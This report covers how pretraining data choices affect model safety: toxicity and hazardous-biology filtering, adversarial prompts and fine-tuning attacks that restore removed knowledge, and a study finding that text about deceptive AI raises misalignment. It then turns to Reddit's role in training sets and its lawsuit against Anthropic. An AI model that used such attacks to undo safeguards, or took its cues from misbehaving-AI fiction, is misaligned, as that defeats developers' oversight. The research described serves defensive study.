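They then measured two abilities. To test toxic output, they used the method of Gehman and colleagues and counted the sentence openings that led to at least one toxic continuation. To test recognition, they trained each model further on labelled examples of hateful and offensive text and checked how well it sorted new ones. They also tested question answering. These are the results for C4, with the last two columns showing changes relative to the unfiltered model:

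| Documents removed | Text kept | Harmless openings with a toxic continuation | Recognising toxicity | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 41.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | 40.3% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | 34.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | 30.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | 19.8% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Toxicity below 0.06 | 92% | 49.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

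The strictest filter more than halved toxic output, but it removed nearly two fifths of the text and made the model worse at the other two tasks. Some of the decline in question answering may come from having less text. The reverse filter (last row) removed the least toxic documents, and the resulting model had the best recognition and the most toxic output in the table.

Filtering with C4's original list of banned words did about as well as the classifier at the 0.5 threshold. It kept 79 per cent of the text, reduced the figure for harmless openings to 31.8 per cent and lowered recognition by 1.8 per cent.

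Even the model trained with the strictest filter produced a toxic continuation for 55 per cent of toxic openings, compared with 85 per cent for the model trained without a filter. Gehman and colleagues had seen something similar when they trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic text, and wondered whether models memorise toxic examples or unlearn them less easily. That cannot fully explain the later result, because the filter had removed the most toxic documents before training began. The model may have learned to produce toxic text from milder rudeness that the filter let through.

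Longpre and colleagues also removed whole sources from the Pile, one at a time:

| Source removed | Share of the Pile | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 7% | −6.2% | −1.3% | −2.7% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 7% | −5.2% | −1.5% | −1.4% |
| Common Crawl | 27% | −2.1% | −1.9% | −4.8% |
| Academic papers other than biomedical | 13% | −1.2% | 0.0% | +0.2% |
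| Biomedical papers | 15% | −0.2% | −0.2% | −1.2% |
| Wikipedia | 2% | +4.2% | −0.4% | −0.3% |

Books did more to raise toxic output than any other source, including Common Crawl, which supplied four times as much text. Replacing web pages with novels should therefore make a model's output more toxic, if anything. Academic papers had little effect on toxicity.

The smaller differences in this table may be noise, because the team trained only one model for each choice. The paper reports that a quality filter keeping 73 per cent of C4 raised toxic output by 11 per cent, but it lists two slightly different sets of scores for the model trained on all of C4. Measured against the other set, the increase would be about 6 per cent. The gap between these two figures gives a rough idea of how much noise to expect.

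Toxicity filters can also harm some groups more than others. Longpre and colleagues cite earlier findings that these filters make models worse at predicting the writing of under-represented communities. They advise developers to prioritize a model's ability to recognize toxic text, and to address toxic output after pretraining, when other methods are available.

### Toxic text can make later correction easier

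In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of keeping toxic text out of pretraining data. They trained versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of clean text from C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They increased the 4chan share from 0 to 25 per cent in steps of 5 and trained two models at each level.

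They then tried several ways of making the finished models less toxic:

- an instruction in the prompt to be respectful
- supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers
- direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it on pairs of better and worse answers
- steering, which finds directions in the model's internal activity that separate toxic from harmless text, and pushes the activity away from toxicity as the model writes

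The table gives the average toxicity of continuations on ToxiGen, a set of statements about minority groups, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method used after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

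The model pretrained on some 4chan text was more toxic than the one pretrained without it before any correction, but less toxic after every method of correction. The advantage was large for steering and DPO but under two points for supervised fine-tuning, a very common form of post-training. Steering worked best when about 10 per cent of the pretraining text came from 4chan, and the benefit shrank above that share.

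Strong steering made the 4chan model worse at predicting ordinary web text, which the toxicity scores don't measure. Its loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23, roughly equivalent to going from an even choice among 14 tokens to one among 25. Weak steering is the fairer comparison because it barely changed the loss. The 4chan model with weak steering was still less toxic than the C4 model with medium steering, which raised the C4 model's loss by more.

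The proposed explanation is geometric. A model represents features of text, such as toxicity, as directions in a space with fewer dimensions than there are features, so some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap for a feature i as

E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all other features j,

where v_i is the feature's direction, written as a vector of length one. A value of 0 means the direction is independent of all others, and a value of 1 means it coincides with another. If toxicity overlaps heavily with, say, informality, then pushing a model away from one also pushes it away from the other. In a toy model with four dimensions and twelve features, rarely seen features overlapped most, and the overlap fell as the team added more examples of them.

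The evidence for this in the language models themselves is weaker. The team trained simple classifiers to detect toxicity from the activity of individual attention heads, small components of the model. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher when 4chan made up 25 per cent of the pretraining text than when it was left out. But more heads reached high accuracy, and steering acts only on the most accurate ones.

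The team also attacked the models with prompts that a program had optimised to draw out harmful answers. Under strong steering, the attack worked on 46 per cent of prompts against the C4 model and 38.5 per cent against the model with 10 per cent 4chan text. With 200 prompts, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

The two studies' results agree where they measured the same things. In both, more toxic text made an uncorrected model more toxic and better at recognising toxicity. They seem to conflict only because people cite the 2023 result as a reason to filter and the 2025 result as a reason not to. A developer has good reason to filter if releasing a base model, meaning one without post-training, but some reason not to if planning to apply DPO or steering.

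That reason does not apply to adding 4chan to a real corpus. The models had a billion parameters and were trained on at most 26 billion tokens, and the comparison was with unusually clean text, whereas ordinary web corpora already contain some toxic text. The result is better evidence against removing all toxic text than for adding 4chan.

### Removing hazardous knowledge

Filtering has worked better on dangerous facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, and for some of the models they filtered out text related to biological weapons. Most of the text came from the DCLM corpus, and the last 50 billion tokens were a midtraining mixture with extra scientific text and instructions.

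The full filter had two stages, a blocklist and a small classifier. To build the blocklist, the team used a language model to extract technical terms from about 15,000 papers on sensitive biology, then narrowed them to 6,178. The filter flagged any document containing at least two of these terms. A simpler version removed every flagged document, or 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents. In the full version, the classifier checked the flagged documents and could restore them. Building and running the full filter took less than 1 per cent as much computing as training the model.

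The test was WMDP-Bio, a set of four-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent, so the team used two stricter versions. One leaves out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. The other doesn't show the choices and instead measures the probability the model assigns to each answer. Guessing scores 25 per cent on both versions.

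| Test | No filter | Blocklist throughout | Blocklist, with the classifier added in midtraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, choices shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazardous biology, choices hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer choices were hidden, but when the choices were shown, they beat guessing by between half and three fifths as much as the unfiltered model did. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models had learned general tricks for multiple-choice questions. The filters did little damage to performance on other tests. The rise in the last column comes almost entirely from one test of predicting a passage's final word, so it is not good evidence that filtering improves a model.

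Anthropic reported a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). It used a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch on the remaining text. Accuracy on a test of this knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so filtering removed a third of the margin above chance. Anthropic reported that the models kept their useful abilities. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering removed between two fifths and half of the margin above chance on the multiple-choice test. The two studies used different models, filters and questions, so the difference in their results is weak evidence about which filter is better.

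Both experiments tested knowledge rather than the ability to make a weapon, which also takes planning, equipment and practical skill. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were weak by current standards. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50 per cent on the full WMDP-Bio test.

A filtered model can still use dangerous text that someone gives it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Filtering therefore protects less when a model can search the web, although a person with the same search tool could find the paper without the model's help.

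The team also had a language model rewrite the sensitive papers with errors, some subtle and some obvious, and mixed the rewritten papers into the midtraining data. This did not improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. The false papers may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Scientific papers carry much of the risk

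The *Deep Ignorance* result is a problem for the argument that replacing web pages with scientific papers would make a model safer, because detailed knowledge of viruses and laboratory methods comes mostly from such papers. O'Brien and colleagues read a sample of the documents their filter had removed. Those from a collection of academic papers were commonly about biomedicine, public health and virology. Scientific papers were also a common source of likely hazardous knowledge among the removed web pages.

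A mixture that favours academic papers, as OLMo 3's does, gives a model more chemistry, medicine and virology unless the builder also filters the papers by subject. Peer review and good prose don't make this material safer, since an accurate paper is more useful to an attacker than a muddled forum post. The usual filters don't help either, because a paper on how a virus spreads between mammals contains no insults for a toxicity filter to catch, and a classifier for educational value may score it highly.

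Filtering papers by subject also removes useful medical research. The removed papers included one on whether infections contribute to Crohn's disease and another on markers of hepatitis B in blood cells. The medical filtering experiment described earlier suggests that a model that has never read such work will be less useful to doctors and biologists. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps its model on its own servers could train it on filtered text and give trusted users a version that can look up the missing papers.

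The blocklist also removed a great deal of harmless text, including a Wikipedia article on a basketball tournament cancelled because of Covid-19, a news report on oil prices during the pandemic, and a programmer's question about protecting compiled code. When the team had the classifier check the flagged documents at an ordinary threshold of 0.5, it removed only 0.94 per cent of the pretraining documents, a ninth as many as the blocklist alone, so most of what the blocklist removed was probably harmless.

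The team accepted these errors because it wanted to miss as little hazardous text as possible. The blocklist caught 98 per cent of the sensitive documents in a test set. A developer that has less web text to spare, or that mainly wants the papers, would need a more precise filter.

### Behaviour as an AI system

Filtering seems to affect what a model knows differently from how it tends to act. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering can remove technical knowledge because such knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the corpus. They suggest that a tendency to insult people or go along with a harmful request requires no precise knowledge, and that a model can pick it up from almost anywhere. This hypothesis fits the results on toxicity and hazardous biology, but no one has tested it directly by filtering for both in the same set of models.

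Text about AI is a special case because a model may learn from it what AI systems are like. The web has a lot of fiction and argument about machines that deceive their makers or seize power. If a model learns to treat this as normal behaviour for an AI, warnings about dangerous AI could help make the model dangerous.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models with varying amounts of text about AI behaving well or badly. Adding synthetic documents about misbehaving AI made the models more misaligned, meaning they acted against their developers' intentions more often. Adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered the misalignment score from 45 to 9 per cent. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

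That is a large change, and it came from adding chosen text rather than from cleaning the corpus. A filter for spam, abuse or poor grammar would leave in most stories and essays about dangerous AI, and books contain plenty of them. The result is therefore much stronger evidence for paying attention to text about AI than for preferring curated text in general. It is also unclear how well a score on test scenarios predicts what a much larger model does when it carries out long tasks with real tools.

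Another approach is to put examples of good conduct into pretraining. Maini and colleagues did this in *Safety Pretraining* (2025), which treats harmful web text in three ways:

- A language model rewrites a harmful page so that it keeps the useful information but explains why the behaviour is dangerous.
- It turns the worst pages into conversations in which someone makes a harmful request and the assistant declines, gives a reason and, where appropriate, offers a safer alternative.
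- A program scatters a warning marker through harmful text, so that the model learns to associate the marker with such material.

After training, a search procedure called SafeBeam uses the marker to filter the model's output. As the model writes, SafeBeam keeps several possible continuations and drops those that the model predicts are likely to lead to the marker. This filter relies on the model's knowledge of harmful text, which a model trained only on safe pages would lack.

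*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports that these methods improve refusals and resistance to adversarial prompts. Maini co-wrote both papers, so this is not an independent assessment.

### Safety that survives later training

Anyone who downloads a model's parameters can train it further, and the "Brain Rot" study showed that even training on harmless text can weaken a chat model's refusals. Advocates of filtering hope that safety built in during pretraining will last longer than safety added at the end of training.

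There is good evidence that filtering hazardous knowledge out of pretraining text makes a model safer. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models by training them on sensitive biology papers for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models were far more resistant than models protected only by circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen topics. Earlier safeguards of that kind had generally failed within a few hundred steps. Training on unrelated Wikipedia articles also quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not give the filtered models the knowledge they lacked.

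The researchers acknowledge that this resistance has limits. Each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so a determined attacker could run a longer one. Good training text may be harder to get than computing power, since the WMDP collection of papers and questions cost over $200,000 to make. Filtering and circuit breaking worked better together than separately, because circuit breaking made it harder for the models to use biology papers placed in the prompt. But no combination withstood an attacker who retrained the model and then supplied the papers.

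The evidence on how cleaner text affects a model's conduct conflicts. Sam and colleagues report large improvements from the *Safety Pretraining* methods in models that had been further trained on harmless text. But when O'Brien and colleagues tested variants of a filtered model from that project, the variants did not consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered models, and they were vulnerable to prompts filled with examples of bad answers. The two groups may have been partly evaluating different things, since removing harmful pages and rewriting them are separate treatments.

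Sam and colleagues asked when developers should introduce the rewritten pages, refusals and markers. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, mostly educational web pages, code, mathematics and synthetic text. Each model saw only safe text until the researchers introduced the safety material, which they did at the start, after 20 per cent of training, after 60 per cent, or not at all. They tested how often each model complied with harmful requests.

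| Test, with ordinary text generation | Safest starting point |
|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% |
| Against optimised adversarial prompts | 20% or 60% |
| After further training on school mathematics | 0% or 20%, according to the detailed results |

The base models trained only on safe text were the least safe, which is direct evidence against the idea that a model cannot do what is absent from its training data. A model can comply with a harmful request without having seen one before, and if it was never trained on harmful text, it may have little basis for telling such a request from an ordinary one.

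The best starting point depended on how the model generated its answers. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning worked best, presumably because the model had more practice with the warning marker. Simple classifiers also separated safe from harmful text more cleanly using the internal activity of models that started early.

The paper's summary recommends starting after 20 to 60 per cent of training and says the benefit is clearest after further harmless training. In the detailed results for that test, starting at 0 or 20 per cent worked best. Only starting at about 20 per cent fits both the recommendation and the results, so it would be a reasonable default for a model that uses ordinary text generation.

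Introducing the safety material early did not make the models less capable. Models trained on it from the start averaged 37.2 per cent on seven general tests, compared with 36.1 per cent for models never trained on it. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the scores were 12.7 and 6.0 per cent. Models trained on the material earlier also complied with more harmless requests, so their safety did not come from refusing everything.

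The experiment cannot fully separate timing from quantity. A model that starts on safety material at 60 per cent sees less of it than one that starts at 0, and the team did not adjust for this. The earliest start did not score best on every test, which suggests that more safety material is not always better, but the best result might still reflect a moderate amount of it rather than a good starting point. The reported variation also appears to come from sampling each model's answers several times, not from training each model several times, so small differences between starting points could be due to chance.

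### What developers report about their own filters

Several frontier developers have mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining text. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed these statements in 2025 and found no precise details about what the developers removed, how much they removed, how they filtered it, or how they checked the result. Outsiders therefore can't compare these filters with the published experiments.

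Reflection AI publishes more than most about how it chose text for Beam, its open-weight model. Its rules and classifiers, described earlier, select for subject and quality, and the company describes the 23.8 trillion tokens of pretraining text as diverse and carefully curated. The headline safety results are for the finished model, which refuses harmful requests or steers the conversation elsewhere 88.9 per cent of the time and complies with 81.5 per cent of harmless requests.

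Those figures were measured after safety training that included reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores given to its answers, so they can't show how much the choice of pretraining text contributed. They do show that Beam failed to comply fully with nearly one harmless request in five, a problem that toxicity tests don't measure. A developer could always raise the first figure by accepting a lower second one.

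### Whether anyone has isolated Reddit's effect

No published experiment appears to have compared the safety of matched models trained with and without Reddit posts. The closest evidence comes from text that differs from Reddit in important ways.

None of these studies, including "Brain Rot", measured the effect of Reddit posts themselves. Longpre and colleagues lowered toxic output by about 5 per cent by removing pages that Reddit users had linked to, but other people wrote nearly all of those pages. The Pile's social category contained chat logs, emails, subtitles and posts from the technology forum Hacker News, but nothing from Reddit. Removing it changed toxic output by only 0.4 per cent, though the category made up just over 1 per cent of the text. Li and colleagues used 4chan because it is extremely abusive, so their result can't be applied to a forum where moderators delete much of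 the abuse.

Reddit is also too varied to have a single effect on safety. A subreddit for insults and one for chemistry questions would probably have opposite effects on toxic output, and the chemistry one might have more effect on a model's hazardous knowledge. Dolma's filtered Reddit text should be milder than a raw archive, so results from one may not hold for the other.

A team could run the missing experiment by training one group of small models only on filtered web pages and another on the same number of tokens, with a tenth of that text replaced by Reddit posts. Both groups would get the same post-training. The team would need to test toxic output, hazardous knowledge, refusals and resistance to further training both before and after post-training, because the 4chan results reversed between those stages.

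Telling a real effect from chance would require several models in each group, but training them would cost little. Each of the billion-parameter models in the 4chan study took less than 12 hours on 16 H100 processors, or about $480 at the rental price assumed earlier of $2.50 an hour per processor. Ten such runs would cost less than $5,000, before post-training and testing.

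## What developers have done about Reddit

Developers have had to decide what to do about Reddit without results from the experiment described above. Makers of open models publish enough for outsiders to follow their choices, which have varied widely. For the leading commercial models, most of the evidence comes from licensing deals, a lawsuit and short disclosures that European law requires.

### Reddit's part in eight training sets

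The table separates the three routes described earlier: Reddit posts used directly, other pages that Reddit users helped select, and general web crawls, which may include Reddit pages. The entries for OPT (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022), PaLM (Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues, 2022) and LLaMA (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) come from those models' papers.

| Year | Model or corpus | Reddit posts as a source | Reddit's influence on the choice of other pages | Share from general web crawls |
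|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | GPT-2 | None listed | Links on Reddit supplied the whole corpus | None |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | None listed | Links on Reddit supplied 22% of the mixture and some of the quality classifier's good examples | 60% |
| 2022 | OPT | Yes, share not given | Included OpenWebText2 | Not given |
| 2022 | PaLM | 50% "social media conversations", sites not named | None listed | 27% |
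| 2023 | LLaMA | None listed | None listed | 82% |
| 2024 | Dolma | 2.9% of tokens | None listed | 81% |
| 2025 | OLMo 2 | None listed | Reddit answers were half of the quality classifier's good examples | Over 95% |
| 2025 | OLMo 3 | None in pretraining; exercises based on Reddit posts in midtraining | Reddit answers were among the classifier's good examples | 76% |

When training GPT-3, OpenAI oversampled pages that Reddit users had linked to. WebText2, an enlarged version of the WebText collection of these pages, held about 4 per cent of the available tokens but supplied 22 per cent of the training mixture.

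Zhang and colleagues at Meta took the Reddit posts for OPT from Pushshift, an archive later used for Dolma, and kept only the longest chain of comments in each thread, which discarded about two thirds of the text. They suspected that unmoderated social media text had made OPT more likely to produce toxic text and also better at detecting it. Longpre and colleagues later found the same two effects when they varied toxicity filters.

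It is unclear how much of PaLM's 50 per cent came from Reddit, because the paper doesn't name the sites and the conversations were in many languages. LLaMA's listed sources don't include Reddit, but over four fifths of its text came from web crawls that may have included Reddit pages. The same uncertainty applies to every later row.

OLMo 3's list of pretraining sources doesn't include Reddit, but Ai2 still used Reddit posts in midtraining. A language model turned Reddit threads into question-and-answer exercises, which make up a set called Reddit To Flashcards. This set supplies about 6 billion of the stage's 100 billion tokens, which is twice Reddit's share of Dolma but far less text. Because a model rewrote the posts, a search for copied Reddit comments would probably miss them.

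### Quality, access and law

Apart from Zhang and colleagues' remarks on toxicity, there is little evidence that builders of open models tried Reddit posts, found them poor and dropped them, though the table might suggest this. Ai2's researchers kept long, well-rated Reddit posts in Dolma after testing several ways of formatting them. When they built OLMo 2, they replaced most of Dolma's web text with the DCLM corpus and changed many other sources too, so they may have dropped the Reddit archive for reasons other than its quality. They then chose Reddit threads as raw material for midtraining, the stage for which developers save their best text.

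Reddit posts became harder to collect in 2023. In April Reddit announced that it would charge heavy users of its API, the interface through which programs request posts, and in May it cut off Pushshift's access. Dolma's Reddit archive ends in March 2023. LLaMA came out in February, before the announcement, so the charge can't be why its developers left Reddit posts out.

Reddit's terms of access were a bigger obstacle to collecting text than its price, because they forbade using posts to train AI models without permission. Reddit charged $0.24 per 1,000 requests, and one request can return up to 100 posts. At that rate, fetching the 377 million posts in Dolma would cost about $900.

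In mid-2024 Reddit also changed its robots.txt, the file that lists which pages crawlers should not visit. The file now covers the whole site and applies to all crawlers except those with which Reddit has made other arrangements. Compliance is voluntary, so Reddit also blocks crawlers it doesn't recognise. In 2025 it restricted the Internet Archive as well, saying that AI companies had taken posts from the archive's copies.

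Access may narrow further. Reddit planned to test a version of the site mainly for logged-in users in some countries outside the United States in the last quarter of 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Reddit's Estimated Visits Fell 13% in October* (2026). A crawler without an account could presumably collect little from that version.

None of these changes removed the text that people had already copied. Old Pushshift files and Common Crawl snapshots still circulate, and Ai2 included Reddit posts when it published Dolma. Developers can therefore get Reddit text from before 2023 fairly easily, but for text from 2026 they must get Reddit's permission or risk a dispute.

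The older text is available, but its legal position is less clear. Reddit's user agreement restricts automated copying, and Reddit relies on it in its suit against Anthropic. Users keep the copyright in their posts and give Reddit a licence to use them. A developer who downloads an archive from someone else may never have agreed to Reddit's terms, but could still face copyright claims from the users who wrote the posts.

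Developers who thought Reddit text was poor would leave it out even if it were free, while those held back by access or law would use it if they could get permission. Two of the largest developers got permission to use Reddit text.

### The developers who pay

Google and OpenAI both signed licences with Reddit in 2024. Google reportedly pays $60 million a year to train on Reddit posts (IBTimes UK, *Why Reddit Stock Is Dropping*), and OpenAI's licence also permits training. Reddit's share prospectus of February 2024, which came before the OpenAI deal, put the total value of its data licences at $203 million over two to three years.

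Google's licence costs well under about $670,000 a year per billion tokens. That figure is the annual fee divided by the 89 billion tokens that Soldaini and colleagues kept for Dolma, but the licence covers much more text, along with a steady supply of new posts. The figure is about 16 times the estimate given earlier for buying and scanning used books, which is a single payment. Google and OpenAI can also use the posts to answer questions about recent events or display them in their products. Both companies want Reddit's text enough to pay for it, but the payments don't measure how much it improves a pretrained model.

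In July 2026, Google's licence was close to expiring. IBTimes UK, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Reddit's executives had discussed whether to renew it. They were worried that Google's search engine now answers questions from Reddit posts without sending readers to the site. Reddit's shares fell about 9 per cent on the news. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, had recently described the partnerships with Google and OpenAI as valuable to both sides, and neither company had announced an end to its agreement.

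Reddit reports data licensing within "other revenue", which was $39 million in the first quarter of 2026, or 6 per cent of the total, according to Barchart's *Reddit Could Limit Google's Access to Its Content* (2026). IBTimes UK gives third-quarter revenue of $895 million, including $847 million from advertising, which leaves $48 million in other revenue. Google reportedly pays about $15 million a quarter, so a sudden end to its payments should have been visible. Google's licence was probably still in force, or continuing on similar terms, through September, but the figures don't show whether the companies had agreed a renewal.

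Reddit argues that its text is valuable because it records people talking to one another in their own words. In July 2026, *Reddit's CEO sure seems frustrated with Google's AI overviews* (Bell, 2026) quoted Huffman as saying that "people don't want a summary of reddit, they want reddit". He was talking about readers, though, and a discussion that people enjoy reading isn't necessarily good training text. Reddit also has an obvious interest in having its text valued highly.

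Independent evidence supports a narrower version of the claim. DCLM's classifier picked better web pages when its examples of good text included popular answers from r/explainlikeimfive than when they came from Wikipedia. La Cava and colleagues found little machine-written text among long Reddit comments up to the end of 2024. Neither result is much evidence about short jokes and arguments, which make up many of the site's posts.

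### Reddit's suit against Anthropic

Anthropic has no licence with Reddit, but its researchers used Reddit comments for *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). They trained preference models, which score answers by how much people are likely to approve of them, partly on pairs of comments with different vote totals, taken from selected subreddits.

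Reddit later cited this paper as evidence that Anthropic knew how useful Reddit's text was. The paper shows that Anthropic had Reddit posts and thought some subreddits were better than others. However, a preference model is separate from the chatbot it helps to train, so the paper is not evidence of what Claude's pretraining corpus contained. The work also came before Reddit began charging for access and restricting crawlers.

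In July 2024, after Huffman complained about companies that used Reddit's content without paying, an Anthropic spokesperson said that Reddit had been on the company's crawler block list since mid-May. Reddit disputes this and claims that Anthropic's bots kept visiting after July 2024 (Field, *Reddit sues Anthropic, alleging its bots accessed Reddit more than 100,000 times*).

Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, accusing it of scraping the comments of millions of users and intentionally training on their personal data without asking for consent (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic said it disagreed with the claims and would defend itself "vigorously".

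The number of visits matters more to the legal dispute than to the make-up of a corpus. If each of 100,000 visits had collected a different thread of 2,000 tokens, the total would be 200 million tokens, or 0.002 per cent of a 10-trillion-token corpus. Anthropic could have obtained much more Reddit text from Common Crawl or an old archive without visiting the site. A visit also doesn't show that the text was used for training, since AI companies run crawlers for search and for answering users' questions too.

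Reddit's server logs should record each visitor's network address and declared name. Other people's bots can use the name of Anthropic's bot, so the logged addresses would need to be checked against those Anthropic used. No court has yet tested that evidence.

### From state court to federal court and back

Reddit filed the case under California law in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court. Anthropic moved it to federal court on 3 July 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shifts Reddit's AI Scraping Lawsuit to Federal Court* (2025), the company argued that most of the claims were really about copying, which federal copyright law governs.

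In August 2025, Reddit filed a *Plaintiff's Notice of Motion and Motion to Remand Improperly Removed Action*, asking for the case to be sent back to state court. Anthropic replied that Reddit's "mere labels" could not change what the suit was about, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court*. An intellectual property lawyer quoted in the article thought Reddit wanted to avoid a pure copyright case because it would be harder to prove.

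On 30 March 2026, federal judge Trina Thompson sided with Reddit and sent its AI scraping suit against Anthropic back to state court, Bloomberg Law reported the next day in *Reddit Gets Anthropic AI Scraping Suit Sent Back to State Court* (2026).

*Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026) quotes a finding from Thompson's order that Reddit's user agreement binds both companies. But Thompson was deciding only which court should hear the case, and she relied on Reddit's allegations, which Anthropic had not yet had to answer. At the hearing, Anthropic's lawyer agreed with her that the user agreement lets bots onto the site but forbids scraping. He also called the supposed contract "an allegation of a bargain".

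Back in state court, Anthropic filed a demurrer, which asks the court to dismiss claims that have no legal basis even if the alleged facts are true. Judge Harold Kahn of San Francisco Superior Court heard it on 12 August 2026, according to Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026). Miller (2026), in *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit*, reports that he seemed receptive to Reddit's argument about its users' privacy.

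The September ruling must have come from the state court (case number CGC-25-625892), because the federal court had sent the case away almost six months earlier, the August hearing took place in the state court, and federal courts no longer use demurrers. The National Law Review (2026), however, attributes the ruling to a federal district judge, dates it 19 September and gives the federal case number. Berg (2026) refers only to "a San Francisco judge", which could mean either court.

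### What the September ruling decided

The central issue in the dispute was preemption, the rule that federal copyright law displaces some state-law claims. Under section 301 of the Copyright Act, a state claim fails if the material is of a kind that copyright covers and the right the claim protects is equivalent to one of copyright's exclusive rights, such as the right to make copies. A claim can avoid preemption if it requires an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from a complaint about copying.

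Reddit made five claims. The descriptions below draw on Mondaq's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* and the outcomes on the National Law Review:

| Claim | Basis | Outcome in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Anthropic broke the user agreement's limits on how people may access the site | Goes ahead |
| Interference with contract | Anthropic bypassed measures that protect users' privacy, which Reddit has promised its users | Goes ahead |
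| Unfair competition | Anthropic misappropriated content and falsely claimed to obey robots.txt | Goes ahead |
| Unjust enrichment | Anthropic profited from content it obtained by bypassing safeguards | Reddit may revise the claim |
| Trespass to chattels | Anthropic's bots interfered with Reddit's property, meaning its servers | Reddit may revise the claim |

The privacy argument depends partly on deletion. When a user deletes a post, Reddit can remove it from the site but not from a copy that someone else has scraped. When Reddit sued Anthropic, its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said that Reddit's licences protect users' right to delete their content. Anthropic has no licence and has made no such agreement with Reddit.

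If the contract claim succeeds, other sites could also use their terms of use to restrict training, even where copyright law allows it. Anthropic persuaded Judge Alsup in the authors' case that training on books was fair use. But fair use is a defence against copyright claims, as Rijo points out, and doesn't excuse a breach of contract.

In August 2026 a federal judge in New York dismissed Reddit's unfair competition and unjust enrichment claims against the AI search company Perplexity and the data company SerpApi, finding that copyright law preempted them. Mealey's reported in *Judge* (2026) that Reddit could still pursue its claim that the companies had evaded technical protections. Koenig (2026) reported in *Legit Purpose, Int'l Home Can't Stop Reddit Scraping Claims* that in December the judge also largely refused to dismiss the claims against Oxylabs, a Lithuanian scraping company.

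The companies in that suit allegedly took Reddit posts from Google's search results, which is another way Reddit text can spread after Reddit has closed its own pages to crawlers.

The Anthropic case was still pending after the September ruling. The judge decided only that most of Reddit's claims could proceed. Reddit has not yet had to prove that Anthropic scraped the site after May 2024 or trained Claude on what it collected.

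### What the European summaries disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's template for the summary has developers list the most relevant domain names their crawlers visited, which would show whether reddit.com was a major source.

The table compares Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026).

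| | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of summary | 23 July 2026 | 2 September 2026 | 8 July 2026 |
| Amount of text | Over 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens |
| Crawler | ClaudeBot | GPTBot | xAI Web Crawler |
| Period of crawling | March 2024 to July 2026 | About March 2013 to May 2026 | January 2024 to June 2026 |
| Sites crawled | Technical documentation, open-source software, reference, document-sharing and mathematics sites | Research, patent, legal and government sites, document hosts, "community and general-interest sites", regional portals | Much the same kinds as OpenAI lists, including "community sites" |
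| Common Crawl | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Commercial licences | Yes, partners not named | Partnerships, partners not named | Yes, partners not named |

None of the three companies names Reddit. OpenAI's "community and general-interest sites" could well include it, as could xAI's "community sites". xAI also lists social media posts among its training text, and some evidently come from the social network X, because xAI describes an opt-out for X users. Anthropic doesn't mention forums, but it gives its categories only as examples. It adds that the crawled sites include .com, .org and .net addresses, a description broad enough to include Reddit and most other sites.

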